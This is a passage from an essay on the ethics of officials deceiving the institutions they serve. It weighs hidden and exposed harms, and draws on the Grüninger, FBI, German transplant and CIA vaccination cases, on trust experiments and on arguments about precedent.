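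She also remarks that Britain and other countries spent two or three decades strengthening accountability while polls generally recorded declining trust. Scandals or harsher news coverage, rather than the checks, might have caused the decline, but the pattern still weakens the assumption that an institution can regain lost trust through more inspection.

### The harm nobody notices

Harm to the institution belongs in the judgment even when the deceiver is right to expect to escape detection, because an undetected deception still leads the institution to make decisions based on something false. In the Page case, the FBI monitored Page for 11 months before the deception was exposed. The Justice Department later accepted that the last two applications had not established probable cause, the legal standard for surveillance. Exposure let the department correct the record and led the FBI to set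 aside everything it had collected.

False information also carries over into later documents and decisions that rely on it. The mistakes in the first application reappeared in each renewal because the people preparing the renewals built on earlier work. Something similar could have happened with St Gallen's refugee totals, which Grüninger had kept artificially level. An official who used the totals to plan relief, or to judge whether the border closure was working, would have reached the wrong conclusion without opening an individual file.

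Deception also damages trust, even when nobody notices the deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in those who really are trustworthy. Before anyone suspected the false dates, Bern's trust in St Gallen may have been justified, but it was no longer well-grounded, as warranted trust must be. Bern kept giving discretion to an officer who was using it for a purpose Bern had forbidden.

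This loss is real but easy to exaggerate. Grüninger's reports on burglaries may have been as accurate as ever, so the institution's trust in him may have become unwarranted only on matters involving refugees. The loss would grow if he later found it easier to falsify other files, which is the kind of hidden risk to a liar's own habits that Bok describes. Not every decision based on false information is a harm, either, since a true date would have helped Bern expel someone. Whether an institution deserves accurate reports for such a purpose is a separate question.

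### An invented example

An invented example shows how hidden and exposed deceptions add up. The director of a regional office receives reports from inspectors of care homes, and one report in five concerns a home with a serious fault. The inspectors always report a sound home as "all clear", but when they find a fault they hide it with probability *p*, perhaps because they expect the director to close the home and split up its residents. The director sends someone to check an "all clear" unless she is at least 95 per cent sure that it is true.

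Out of 100 reports, 80 concern sound homes, and all of these are true all clears. The other 20 concern faulty homes, and 20 × *p* of these are false all clears. The director can't tell the true all clears from the false ones, so her confidence in any all clear should be 80 ÷ (80 + 20*p*).

| Chance that inspectors hide a fault (*p*) | False all clears per 100 reports | Confidence in an all clear | What the director does |
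|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Relies on it |
| 10% | 2 | 97.6% | Relies on it |
| 20% | 4 | 95.2% | Relies on it |
| 25% | 5 | 94.1% | Checks |
| 50% | 10 | 88.9% | Checks |
| 100% | 20 | 80% | Checks |

The director's confidence in an all clear falls to 95 per cent when *p* is about 21 per cent, and beyond that point she stops relying on all clears. If inspectors hid every fault, she would learn nothing from an all clear and would still be only 80 per cent sure, as she was before reading it. The point at which she stops relying on them depends on the stakes. A threshold of 95 per cent makes sense if acting on a false all clear costs 20 times as much as a visit. If it cost 100 times as much, she would need to be 99 per cent sure, and would stop relying on all clears when *p* passed about 4 per cent.

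The director does not know *p* and has to estimate it. Suppose she looks at homes whose faults later came to light and checks whether the inspectors had reported them. If they had reported all ten of the faults she knows about, and she then learns that an inspector hid an eleventh, her estimate rises from zero to one in eleven. Her confidence in an all clear is still 97.8 per cent, so she changes nothing. If they had hidden two of the ten, the same discovery raises her estimate from 20 to 27 per cent. Her confidence falls to 93.6 per cent, and she starts checking every all clear, including those from inspectors who have never hidden anything. With a longer record, of 40 hidden faults out of 200, one more would raise her estimate only to 20.4 per cent, and she would go on relying on the reports.

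The effect of exposing a deception depends on how close the institution already was to its limit and how much other evidence it had. An inspector deciding what to write probably won't know either. Estimates of this kind may also be too low, because faults that inspectors hide come to light less often than faults they report.

When the director crosses her threshold, she goes from no visits to about 85 for every 100 reports, but most of that burden had built up earlier. At a *p* of 20 per cent, she was acting on four false all clears in every 100 reports. Each caused damage equivalent to the burden of 20 visits, for a total of 80. Residents of faulty homes bore those losses, and the office was not charged for them.

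Whether exposure makes matters worse therefore depends on whether it brings the director's estimate closer to the truth. If inspectors really hide 30 per cent of faults, relying on them does harm equivalent to 120 visits per 100 reports, while checking every all clear takes 86 visits, so an exposure that makes her start checking does some good. If they hide only 10 per cent, relying on them does harm equivalent to 40 visits, while checking takes 82. An exposure that frightens her into checking then wastes the equivalent of 42 visits per 100 reports, and all the inspectors come under suspicion that most of them don't deserve. The example leaves out other harms, such as lost discretion and resentment among honest staff, which would make needless checking worse. It also assumes that the director does more good than harm when she learns of a fault, which the inspectors who hide faults evidently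 doubt.

The surveillance court's judges had a little evidence on whether their doubt was justified. In June 2020 the FBI reported on 14 of the 29 applications whose files the auditors had found deficient. It counted 63 minor errors but found a material misstatement or omission in only one application, and it concluded that this did not invalidate the warrant. On those figures, the supporting files were much worse than the applications. Thirteen of the 14 applications, or 93 per cent, had no material error. That is just under the invented director's standard, but 14 cases are far too few to distinguish 93 per cent from 97, and the FBI was reviewing its own applications.

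## What exposed deceptions have cost

The care-home example needed invented numbers because there are no figures for most deceptions. Figures exist for two famous ones because somebody was already counting an activity that depended on trust. Germany was recording its organ donors when a newspaper revealed in 2012 that transplant doctors had falsified patients' data. Pakistan was surveying which children had been vaccinated when The Guardian revealed in 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign to look for Osama bin Laden. Psychologists have also staged small deceptions involving money to compare people who heard a lie with people who did not.

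### The German transplant scandal

Eurotransplant, based in the Dutch city of Leiden, keeps the waiting list that determines who in Germany and its partner countries receives a donated organ first. According to DW's *Organ donations low*, it updates the list from patients' medical reports and judges the urgency of each case by medical criteria. Since December 2006 Germany has allocated livers by urgency, using the MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) score, which rises as a patient gets sicker. Eurotransplant depends on hospital doctors to report their patients' condition truthfully, much as Bern depended on the St Gallen police for refugees' dates of entry.

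In the summer of 2012 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that some doctors had abused this dependence. They had allegedly falsified data or stretched the allocation rules to favour their own patients, according to *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives*, a survey of German students. The aim was to make some patients appear sicker than they were so that they would receive transplants sooner (Associated Press, *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal*, 2013). A commission of the German Medical Association found breaches of the law at liver clinics in Göttingen, Münster, Munich and Leipzig. The German Organ Transplantation Foundation, which coordinates organ removal, listed Regensburg instead of Münster, according to Healthcare in Europe.

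The allocation rules gave doctors who wanted a liver for a patient a growing reason to exaggerate how sick the patient was. Ritschl, in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*, reports that the median score of patients receiving a liver rose from 17 to 28 between the change of rules and 2015. A patient with a score of 20 would once have been sicker than most recipients, but by 2015 was healthier than most of them.

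A doctor who falsified a record to move a patient up the liver transplant list may have saved a life. But there were too few livers, so every patient who moved up pushed others down, and the false record made those others seem less sick by comparison than they were. The refugees Paul Grüninger helped, by contrast, took nobody else's place. Even counting only immediate harm, the doctors' deception was hard to justify, because the people it directly affected included patients who might die waiting.

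The number of deceased donors fell sharply after the news.

| Year | Deceased donors | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,296 or 1,217 | |
| 2011 | 1,200 | −7% or −1% |
| 2012 | 1,046 | −13% |
| 2013 | 876 | −16% |
| 2017 | 797 | −9% |
| 2018 | 933 | +17% |

The counts for 2012 and 2013 come from *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany*. The Local reports 1,200 for 2011 and 1,296 for 2010. It describes these as counts of organs, but the 2011 figure matches the count of donors. *Attitudes and knowledge about post-mortem organ donation* gives 1,217 for 2010 and 933 for 2018.

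Officials and researchers disagree about how much of the fall the scandal caused. In January 2013 the transplantation foundation said the scandal had "massively shaken" the public's faith in the system, and it later blamed the scandal for the decline. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors*, a study of seven university hospitals, also attributes the drop in 2012 to the scandal and notes that donations have not returned to their earlier level. Frank Ulrich Montgomery, then president of the German Medical Association, said the scandal was only one reason and also pointed to inadequate funding.

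Any rough estimate of the scandal's share of the decline in donors depends heavily on the figure used for 2010. If there were 1,296 donors that year, the number was already falling by 96 a year before the scandal broke. At that pace Germany would have had 1,008 donors in 2013 instead of 876, so the scandal would account for 132 of the 324 donors lost since 2011, or about two-fifths. If there were only 1,217 donors in 2010, the earlier fall was 17 a year, and the scandal would account for 290 of the 324, or about nine-tenths.

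Two years are too few to establish a trend, and either estimate would include the effect of anything else that changed in 2012. Longer series are also inconclusive. Ritschl found a stable rate of around 14 donors per million inhabitants from 2006 to 2011 and then a fall to 10.4 in 2015, which suggests a sudden break. According to *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival*, the rate fell steadily from 15.5 per million in 2010 to 9.3 in 2017.

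Opinion surveys suggest that the scandal was not the main explanation. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* notes that Germans' willingness to donate stayed high and stable, and that the number of people with a donor card almost doubled in a decade. By 2018, 36 per cent had a card, up from 11 to 12 per cent around the turn of the century. In 2021 the refusal rate was just under 19 per cent among the 1,280 people whom the foundation considered medically suitable donors.

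This evidence makes it unlikely that the scandal permanently turned Germans against donation. It is weaker evidence about 2012 and 2013, because the refusal figure dates from nine years later, and relatives who had just read about falsified records might have said no even when the patient had a card. Hospital staff might also have become more reluctant to raise the subject with families, which a survey of the public would not detect, but this is conjecture. It is reasonable to conclude that the scandal reduced donations in its first two years by an uncertain amount, but the evidence does not establish that it caused the low number in 2017.

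Some of the loss of trust was probably unwarranted. The accusations concerned places on the waiting list, not declarations of brain death, which two doctors who have no part in removing the organs must make independently. Someone who refused to donate for fear of being declared dead too early was reacting to something the scandal had not revealed. Someone who feared that his liver would go to the wrong patient had better grounds. Either refusal deprived patients on the list of an organ, at a time when more than 1,000 a year were dying in Germany because no organ came in time.

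The institutions responded with more checks. The German Medical Association sent experts to examine every transplant centre, including those where nobody had falsified anything. According to BMJ (2013), the transplantation foundation got new managers, who were supposed to make the system more transparent and win back the public. Legislators amended the transplant law several times and extended government control, and the cabinet adopted plans for a central transplant register. These measures are better evidence of harm to reliance than the donor figures, because they replaced trust in the clinics' reports with inspection. Although donors were counted, nobody seems to have counted the cost of these measures in a form that an agent could use.

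### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effects of a deception with far more data than exist for the German case. In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with that of his sister, who had died in Boston that year. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them the purpose or getting the health authorities' consent. From March 2011 they gave hepatitis B vaccines in a poor neighbourhood, and a few weeks later moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American special forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian reported the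 vaccination scheme on 11 July.

In this case a foreign state agency deceived members of the public and the health workers it used. It did not mislead its own superiors, so the case provides no evidence about how far an institution can rely on its agents, but it does show how much harm the loss of public trust can do.

The Pakistani Taliban quickly exploited the story. They had long spread rumours that polio vaccination was a conspiracy to sterilise Muslims, and now they also accused health workers of being American spies. A religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as proof. The CIA's campaign gave the espionage claim some basis, and news of it probably made the baseless sterilisation claim more credible too.

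Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a household survey that recorded the vaccinations of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, who lived in 115 districts containing 97 per cent of Pakistan's population. Because parents' memories are unreliable, the researchers counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the entry on a vaccination card. Most children who receive the polio vaccine have their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided after the news broke, while parents of children born more than three months before it had usually decided already.

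Vaccination rates can change for many reasons, so the researchers also needed places where the news was likely to matter less. They used the share of the vote that a coalition of Islamist parties had won in each district in 2008. Where that share was high, they expected the Taliban's message to reach more parents and to persuade more of them. They then compared the change between older and younger children in districts with strong Islamist support with the same change in districts with weak support. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In simplified form, the equation is:

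vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support) + birth-month effect + district effect + age effect + other controls

The birth-month effect controls for anything that affected all children born in the same month, such as national economic growth. The district effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as climate or religiosity. The coefficient β measures how much further vaccination fell after the news for each additional unit of Islamist support.

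For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose fell by an estimated 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 points each for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. In districts at the 90th percentile of support, vaccination rates fell by an estimated 23 to 39 per cent relative to those at the 10th percentile. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), the published version, gives the same range. Rates for the polio and combined vaccines fell about 3 points further for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines would sterilise girls in particular. Parents in the affected districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor.

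Polio cases rose too, by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support, which is close to the average number of cases in a district. The researchers had case numbers only for 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for vaccinations. Only about one infected child in 200 shows visible symptoms, so even a small rise in cases can mean the virus has spread widely.

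The design is good at ruling out some other explanations. Before the disclosure, vaccination rates were not diverging between districts with strong and weak Islamist support. Afterwards, the number of polio vaccination drives changed similarly in both groups, so a shortage of vaccinators is unlikely to have caused the fall. The Taliban's campaign of violence against health workers began in July 2012, after the children in the main sample were born.

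However, the method measures a difference between districts, so it cannot detect a fall that affected the whole country equally. Suppose vaccination had dropped from 50 to 46 per cent where Islamist support was weak, and from 50 to 36 per cent where it was strong. The estimated loss would be 10 points, which leaves out the 4 points lost in both. The shared loss was probably small, because vaccination rates at each age barely changed in the quarter of districts with the weakest support.

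The estimate also combines the effects of the CIA's deception with those of the Taliban's lies about it. The declines were concentrated in districts where many people did not follow or trust mainstream media, which suggests that the propaganda caused much of the decline. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann trace the Taliban's campaign against vaccines back to the early 2000s and argue that the CIA's campaign made it more believable. If so, neither campaign would have done as much harm alone. The CIA could not have predicted the size of the effect, but in 2010 it could easily have known that the Taliban were telling parents to distrust vaccinators.

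The damage was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to involve religious leaders and to carry religious texts and videos endorsing vaccines. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools wrote to President Obama to protest against using vaccination programmes for espionage, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged to stop. With that pledge, the government seemed to concede that the method had done too much harm.

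### Trust after a lie in the laboratory

The German and Pakistani cases combined lying with other wrongdoing and news coverage, so they cannot show the effect of a lie alone. In *Promises and lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow tried to separate the effect of a lie from that of the selfish act it accompanied. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with an unseen partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to return.

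The researchers had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Half of the participants also received written promises that the partner would return $12 in each of the first two rounds. Everybody met the same selfish behaviour, but only half also met a lie. (The researchers were themselves deceiving every participant, since there was no partner, and they acknowledged that this practice is controversial.)

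Participants who had not heard the lie trusted the partner again once the partner behaved well, but those who had heard it recovered much less trust. The two groups passed the money equally often in the third round. By the sixth, the deceived group was 36 percentage points less likely to pass it, according to the fitted model's estimates, and the long-run gap was 37 points. A new promise before the third round greatly sped up recovery among people who had not heard a lie but did little for those who had. An apology made no clear difference to either group.

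The lie also reduced what the two players could expect to earn together in the long run from $16.72 to $12.28 a round. The liar would have borne about three-quarters of that loss. This supports Bok's view that liars underestimate the harm to themselves, at least when they must deal with the same person again.

These results are less precise than they look. The long-run gap is extrapolated from a handful of rounds and has a standard error of nearly 0.2, and the comparison without promises or apologies involved only 61 people. The players were strangers who never met. The researchers also noted that their design favoured recovery, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they had kept the money. In ordinary life, someone who stops dealing with a liar never finds out that the liar has reformed.

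The partner in that experiment lied to take the participants' money, whereas officials like Grüninger claim to lie for other people's benefit. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argue that earlier research had confused the effects of lying with those of selfishness. In one of their experiments, 121 adults played a game in which a "Sender" reported the result of a coin toss. Telling the truth would usually earn the Sender $2 and the participant nothing, while lying would usually earn the Sender $1.75 and the participant $1. Participants then learned what the Sender had done and decided whether to trust the Sender with money. Of those whose Sender had lied for their benefit, 56 per cent passed the money on, compared with 32 per cent of those whose Sender had selfishly told the truth.

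Participants might have been repaying a favour, so Levine and Schweitzer repeated the experiment with 257 people who had only watched the Sender deal with somebody else. They still trusted the kind liar more, by 39 per cent to 21. Further experiments showed that this sort of trust depended heavily on good intentions and hardly at all on whether the person had lied.

The trust game measures whether people expect somebody to treat them well, but an institution needs to know whether it can rely on a report. In their last study, Levine and Schweitzer designed a "Rely-or-Verify" game to represent the institution's decision. One player claims that the amount of money in a jar is odd or even. The other can rely on the claim, which earns $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or verify it, which earns $1 either way. Relying earns more on average when the claim is more than two-thirds likely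 to be true, a much lower threshold than the care-home director's.

The 457 participants in this study learned how another person had behaved in four earlier coin games. That person had either lied every time to benefit the receiver or told the truth every time at the receiver's expense. Some participants then played the trust game with that person and others played Rely-or-Verify.

| Record of the other person | Passed money in the trust game | Relied on the claim without checking |
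|---|---|---|
| Four well-meant lies | 57% | 37% |
| Four unhelpful truths | 40% | 57% |

Participants were more willing to trust the kind liar with money but less willing to act on what the liar said. Similarly, the refugees may have been more willing to trust Grüninger, and the officials in Bern less willing to act on his word. In an article for the University of Chicago's business school, Levine concludes that any lie, selfish or well-meant, makes people less likely to believe what the liar says.

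The kind liar mainly lost the trust that an honest person would have earned. In an earlier pilot, 31 per cent of participants relied on the claim of a stranger they knew nothing about. The kind liar did no worse, at 37 per cent, while a record of honesty raised reliance to 57 per cent. An officer who has reported accurately for years therefore has more trust to lose than a new recruit, and the institution that has been able to skip checking him also has more to lose.

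Applying these results to agents is a large step. The lies earned or cost people about a dollar, most of the participants were online volunteers, and no institution was involved. Most importantly, the person the Sender deceived was also the person who benefited. Grüninger deceived Bern to benefit refugees, so federal officials had no reason to be grateful. Their trust in his goodwill might have fallen along with their trust in his reports, so the experiments may understate the damage to Bern's trust.

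### Carrying the figures into a judgment

The added harms matter most in judging the Pakistani campaign. Its immediate harm could have seemed close to nothing, because the vaccines were safe as far as anyone knows. The campaign might also have helped to find the man responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Almost all of the harm came later, to children elsewhere in the country whose parents refused a vaccine. The estimated falls in vaccination are large enough to change the judgment, especially as the campaign may have produced no useful DNA. The German doctors' deception was disproportionate even without counting the lost donors, because the patients they helped were taking organs from patients with a stronger claim.

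An agent cannot simply apply these percentages to another case. Researchers could study these deceptions because their exposure made national or international news, and an exposure that ends in a quiet reprimand produces no comparable data. The figures describe what a major scandal can do, so multiplying them by the chance of being caught would usually overestimate the harm. The relevant probability is the much smaller chance of being caught and causing a scandal of that size. The figures also describe the combined effect of many people's conduct, including that of journalists and, in Pakistan, the Taliban.

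The cases are more useful for identifying who might be hurt. German patients needed strangers to donate organs, and Pakistani children needed their parents to open the door to vaccinators. An agent can ask beforehand whose cooperation would stop if the deception came out, and who depends on that cooperation. In Grüninger's case, the people most likely to be hurt were the refugees in other cantons whom Saly Mayer seems to have worried about. If an officer backdates a stranger's form, the people at risk are other drivers with undeserved fines. They stand to lose much less than a patient waiting for a liver, but the stranger also gains much less.

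## How one deception becomes a precedent for others

Much of the harm from the German and Pakistani scandals came from people who stopped cooperating. A deception can also do precedent harm, by leading people to deceive others. This harm is hard to estimate, partly because people use "precedent" to mean four different things.

Copying happens when other people learn of a deception and do something similar. Habit tends to make the next lie easier for the deceiver. Shared reasons are a matter of logic, since whatever justified the deception would also justify it for anyone else in the same position. Official acceptance happens when a court, or another body with the power to decide, accepts the excuse and so lets others rely on it.

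| Kind of precedent | What links one deception to the next | Must the act become known? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Other people follow the example | Yes, to people who could do the same |
| Habit | The deceiver loses scruples | No |
| Shared reasons | The same justification covers both | No |
| Official acceptance | People rely on the ruling | Yes, to the body that rules, and usually to the public |

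The claims that others will copy a deception, or that deceiving will become a habit, are predictions that evidence can support or weaken. A justification for one deception can also cover similar cases even if nobody ever acts on it again, so the claim that it does is not a prediction. Official acceptance depends on a later decision by someone other than the deceiver.

A deception can spread by example long before its victim finds out, because colleagues often know first. Sidney Dreifuss of the Jewish refugee aid was entering false dates at Grüninger's instigation while the authorities in Bern still relied on the files. Dreifuss was closer to a recruit than an imitator, but anyone else in the office who noticed could have learned how to do it.

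### The argument from copying

People who warn that a justified deception will encourage bad ones usually run several claims together. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The deception becomes known to people who could do something similar.
2. Some of them then deceive an authority when they otherwise would not have.
3. Their deceptions do more harm than good, because they judge worse than the first deceiver or have worse causes.
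4. The first deceiver answers for part of that harm.

The American law professor Dallin Oaks wrote in *Law and Order* that widely publicised disobedience will "invite similar action by others", and he thought it especially dangerous when a public official takes the law into his own hands. But publicity often spreads news of the punishment as well as the act. A policeman who heard about Grüninger in the summer of 1939 would probably have heard that he had lost his job. Others are most likely to copy an example that colleagues know about and superiors either miss or tolerate.

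A US commission made the best-known official attempt to show that disobedience spreads. President Lyndon Johnson set up the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence in June 1968, after years of protest over civil rights and the Vietnam War, to study violence and disrespect for the law. In its final report, *To Establish Justice, to Insure Domestic Tranquility* (1969), seven of the thirteen members said that "erosion of the law is an inevitable consequence of widespread civil disobediences."

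The majority's evidence was weak. They had heard from university heads, one of whom thought civil disobedience was mainly responsible for lawbreaking on campuses. They also pointed to the order of events. Segregationist governors had defied court orders, civil rights leaders had disobeyed injunctions and striking teachers had ignored judges. Students then occupied classrooms and destroyed research data, which the majority described as "following adult example". The students may have been copying, but they also had grievances of their own, including a war they could be drafted to fight, and the order of events is consistent with either explanation.

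All thirteen members approved a longer and more careful section by the staff, who found too little evidence that limited civil disobedience inevitably makes people less respectful of the law. The staff still thought that much of the current disobedience taught the wider public a disastrous lesson. They relied on a consultant's paper about India, where, according to the paper, people had come to respond habitually to alleged failures of government with protests that threatened public order. The staff imagined Americans blocking intersections whenever they wanted a traffic light. Their worry was reasonable, but one country's history cannot separate the effect of earlier protests from the effect of officials ignoring quieter complaints.

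Patricia Harris, a lawyer and former ambassador on the commission, rejected the majority's section. She wrote that "no data developed by or presented to this Commission" showed a significant relationship between conscientious disobedience and violence. In her view, extensive disobedience of this kind was a symptom of society's ills and not a cause. Her explanation could also apply to deception. If police officers in several cantons had falsified dates in 1938, they might all have been reacting to the same border closure, without knowing what the others had done.

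Civil disobedience is a poor model for deception because protesters act openly and often hope that others will join them. Senator Philip Hart tolerated disobedience only from people willing to accept the punishment, which he called "the test of moral conviction". Someone who falsifies a file hopes to avoid punishment, so a colleague who discovers the falsification has less evidence of how seriously the deceiver took the decision, and may copy the act without the same seriousness.

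### Experiments on the spread of rule-breaking

Unlike the commission, experimenters can change one thing and see how people respond. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports six experiments on unsuspecting people in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, notices on a fence told people not to lock bicycles to it and to take a longer way round. When four bicycles stood near the fence but were not locked to it, 73 per cent took the detour, compared with only 18 per cent when the same bicycles were locked to it (Wilson Quarterly, 2009). In another experiment, the researchers left a €5 note in an open mailbox. The share of passers-by who stole it doubled when litter lay around, according to *Experiments Validate Broken Windows Theory* (Halbur, 2008).

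These people broke different rules from the ones they had seen broken. Some walked through a fence after seeing bicycles locked to it, and others stole after seeing litter. The researchers concluded that seeing someone break one rule makes people more likely to break other rules. If the same happens in an office, staff who know that refugee files were falsified might have less regard for rules about expenses or evidence.

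Later work supports a smaller effect. Lanfear, in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, notes that researchers have replicated the study in several other European countries. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the experiments on a much larger scale, with 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighbourhoods, and found a smaller absolute effect than first thought. The broader "broken windows" theory, that visible disorder leads to crime, is in more doubt. Two reviews described in the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do —and Do Not* found that claims in its favour came disproportionately from studies with weak designs.

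The 55-point gap at the fence is no guide to what would happen in a police force, because the passers-by saved a short walk and risked almost nothing, while an officer who falsifies a record risks his career. Four locked bicycles also suggest that several people have ignored the notice and got away with it, whereas a single exposed deception that ends in dismissal suggests that deception gets punished. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that examples have no effect, and they give most reason for concern where rule-breaking is visible, common and unpunished.

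### Who copies, and what they copy

People who copy a deception may well judge worse than the person they copy. They see the act and perhaps hear a one-line explanation, but they don't see the failed attempts to solve the problem honestly.

Still, people with bad motives seldom need a rescuer's example. An officer who takes bribes to change dates does it for the money. Grüninger's example was most likely to move people whose scruples had held them back, some of whom faced the same refugees. Their causes may have been better than the average liar's. A corrupt officer would benefit from the example mainly after he was caught, when he could present himself as another Grüninger. Nobody can say in general whether the extra deceptions such an example inspires would do more harm than good.

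An admired deception can set a good precedent as well as a bad one, so anyone who counts bad imitations against it must also count good ones in its favour. Harris, who had herself refused to obey segregation laws, saw a relationship between the sit-ins of black Americans and the eventual end of those laws.

Which kind of precedent a deception is likely to set depends partly on when it becomes known. Grüninger's rehabilitation in the 1990s followed a long public argument about what he had done and why, so people who learned of the false dates then usually learned about the refugees too. Someone who heard a rumour in a police canteen in 1938 might have learned only that nobody checked the dates. The same deception could have been a dangerous example at first and a valuable one half a century later. Deceivers can influence this a little by choosing whom they tell and explaining their reasons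 to them.

### Harm through another person's choice

Suppose an officer in another canton had heard about the false dates and freely chosen to start selling them. Many people would say that he, not Grüninger, was responsible for the harm. This is the problem of intervening agency, where harm comes about through another person's free choice. If such a choice always cleared the first person of responsibility, the argument from copying would fail, however many copiers there were.

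The principle is too strong in that form. A commander who urges a subordinate to falsify a file is answerable for the result, although the subordinate could have refused. So is someone who lends a gun to a man who has just said whom he wants to shoot. Both could foresee the harm and made a real contribution to it, the commander through influence and the lender by supplying the means. Responsibility is also not a fixed amount to be divided, so blaming the commander does not make the subordinate innocent.

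Consistency gives another reason to reject the strong principle. The harm that Grüninger prevented would also have come through other people's choices, since Swiss officers would have chosen to turn the refugees back and men in Vienna would have chosen to beat them. Nobody ignores those harms for that reason. A defender of Grüninger who counts them in full but ignores every harm done by a copier has to explain the difference. He could correctly say that Grüninger was rescuing people, and that a rescuer need not have caused the wrong he saves people from. But the copier's victims are also people whom somebody's choice has put at risk, and it matters to them whether the risk rises.

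A stranger who copies a deception for money usually bears the blame for his own act, especially if the first deceiver did nothing to encourage him. But judging proportionality means looking ahead, so the judgment should still include copies that the first deceiver can foresee, weighted by how likely they are. Act-consequentialists, who judge an act by whether its own consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, would apply no further discount. People who think it matters who directly causes a harm would give the copies less weight.

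Under either approach, the deceiver's influence makes a large difference. Grüninger commanded a police force, and his men might have treated his conduct as permission. Few people, if any, would copy a clerk whom nobody looks up to and who tells nobody about the deception.

### The deceiver's next lie

If telling one lie makes a person more likely to lie again, they cannot blame the later lies on someone else's choices, because they tell those lies themselves. Jeremy Bentham and Sissela Bok both expected one lie to make others easier. This is plausible, but the evidence on whether breaking one rule corrupts people generally is mixed.

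The commission's staff cited a study of about 300 young black people in a western American city who had taken part in acts of civil disobedience. The study found virtually no delinquency among them and no school drop-outs. Some experts thought that disciplined protest channelled resentment into constructive paths. But these young people acted openly, as part of a movement that expected discipline from them, and a lone official who hides what he has done lacks both safeguards.

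People who break one rule seem more likely to lie, but this may be because of the kind of people they already were. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 participants chose whether to place each of 30 balls according to a rule that cost them money to follow. About a week later they reported the results of die rolls. Their reports averaged 3.86, when honest reports of a fair die should average about 3.5. Participants who had followed the rule more often tended to report lower numbers, a modest correlation of −0.29. The participants chose for themselves whether to break the rule, so the result cannot show that breaking it made them less honest. For the same reason, finding that an exposed officer told many lies does not prove that the first lie made him more dishonest.

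Some later lies are needed to support the first, as when Grüninger filled departed refugees' places in the files. An agent can foresee these lies much better than a change in his own character, so he should count them from the start as part of the deception he is considering.

### Reasons that others could use

The commission's staff quoted an objection from the lawyer Burke Marshall that doesn't require one person to copy another. If the decision to break the law depended on individual conscience, Marshall could not see how Martin Luther King was in a better legal position than Ross Barnett. Barnett, the segregationist governor of Mississippi, also believed deeply in his cause and was willing to go to jail.

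Marshall is right that sincerity alone would justify both men, which is a reason to look for a better justification. The rule "An officer may falsify a record when he believes his orders are unjust" would cover any officer with strong opinions. The rule "An officer may falsify a record when a true one would return people to persecution and no honest means would protect them" would cover far fewer, and not Barnett. How many other deceptions people must accept when they defend one therefore depends on how they describe the reason for it.

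The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar point. As Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, puts it, someone who admits an exception on general grounds is merely replacing a simple rule with a more complicated one. He considers a voter whom somebody asks how he voted in a secret ballot. The voter may think it right to answer falsely, because the questioner ought not to find out. If people stop believing such answers, that only helps to keep the ballot secret. The voter can happily want everyone to follow the same rule. (Rule-consequentialists take this further and choose rules by the effects of people's general acceptance of them.)

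In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant, Immanuel Kant argued that no one has a right to lie, even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Kant thought that a liar does what he can to make people disbelieve declarations in general. In his view, even a lie that hurts no particular person harms humanity, because it "vitiates the very source of right".

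Kant's claim that every lie undermines trust in declarations is about principles. He argued that if truthfulness admitted exceptions for good motives, it would lose the universality that makes it a principle, and the rights that depend on people's declarations would lose their foundation. As a prediction that lies will make people less trusting, the claim would often be false, because it covers even lies that nobody ever discovers. An undiscovered lie to a murderer, for example, doesn't change anyone's trust in declarations.

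An agent can either reject Kant's argument or accept it, in which case no lie is permissible and there is nothing to weigh. But he cannot sensibly weigh "harm to humanity" alongside the number of people expected to copy the lie, because no evidence about later lies could make that harm larger or smaller. The same is true of another argument Sidgwick reports from Kant, that a liar gives up his own human dignity.

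### Acts that are right only if hidden

If the main danger of a deception is that others will copy it, then hiding it well removes most of the danger. Sidgwick followed this reasoning to the uncomfortable conclusion that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly.

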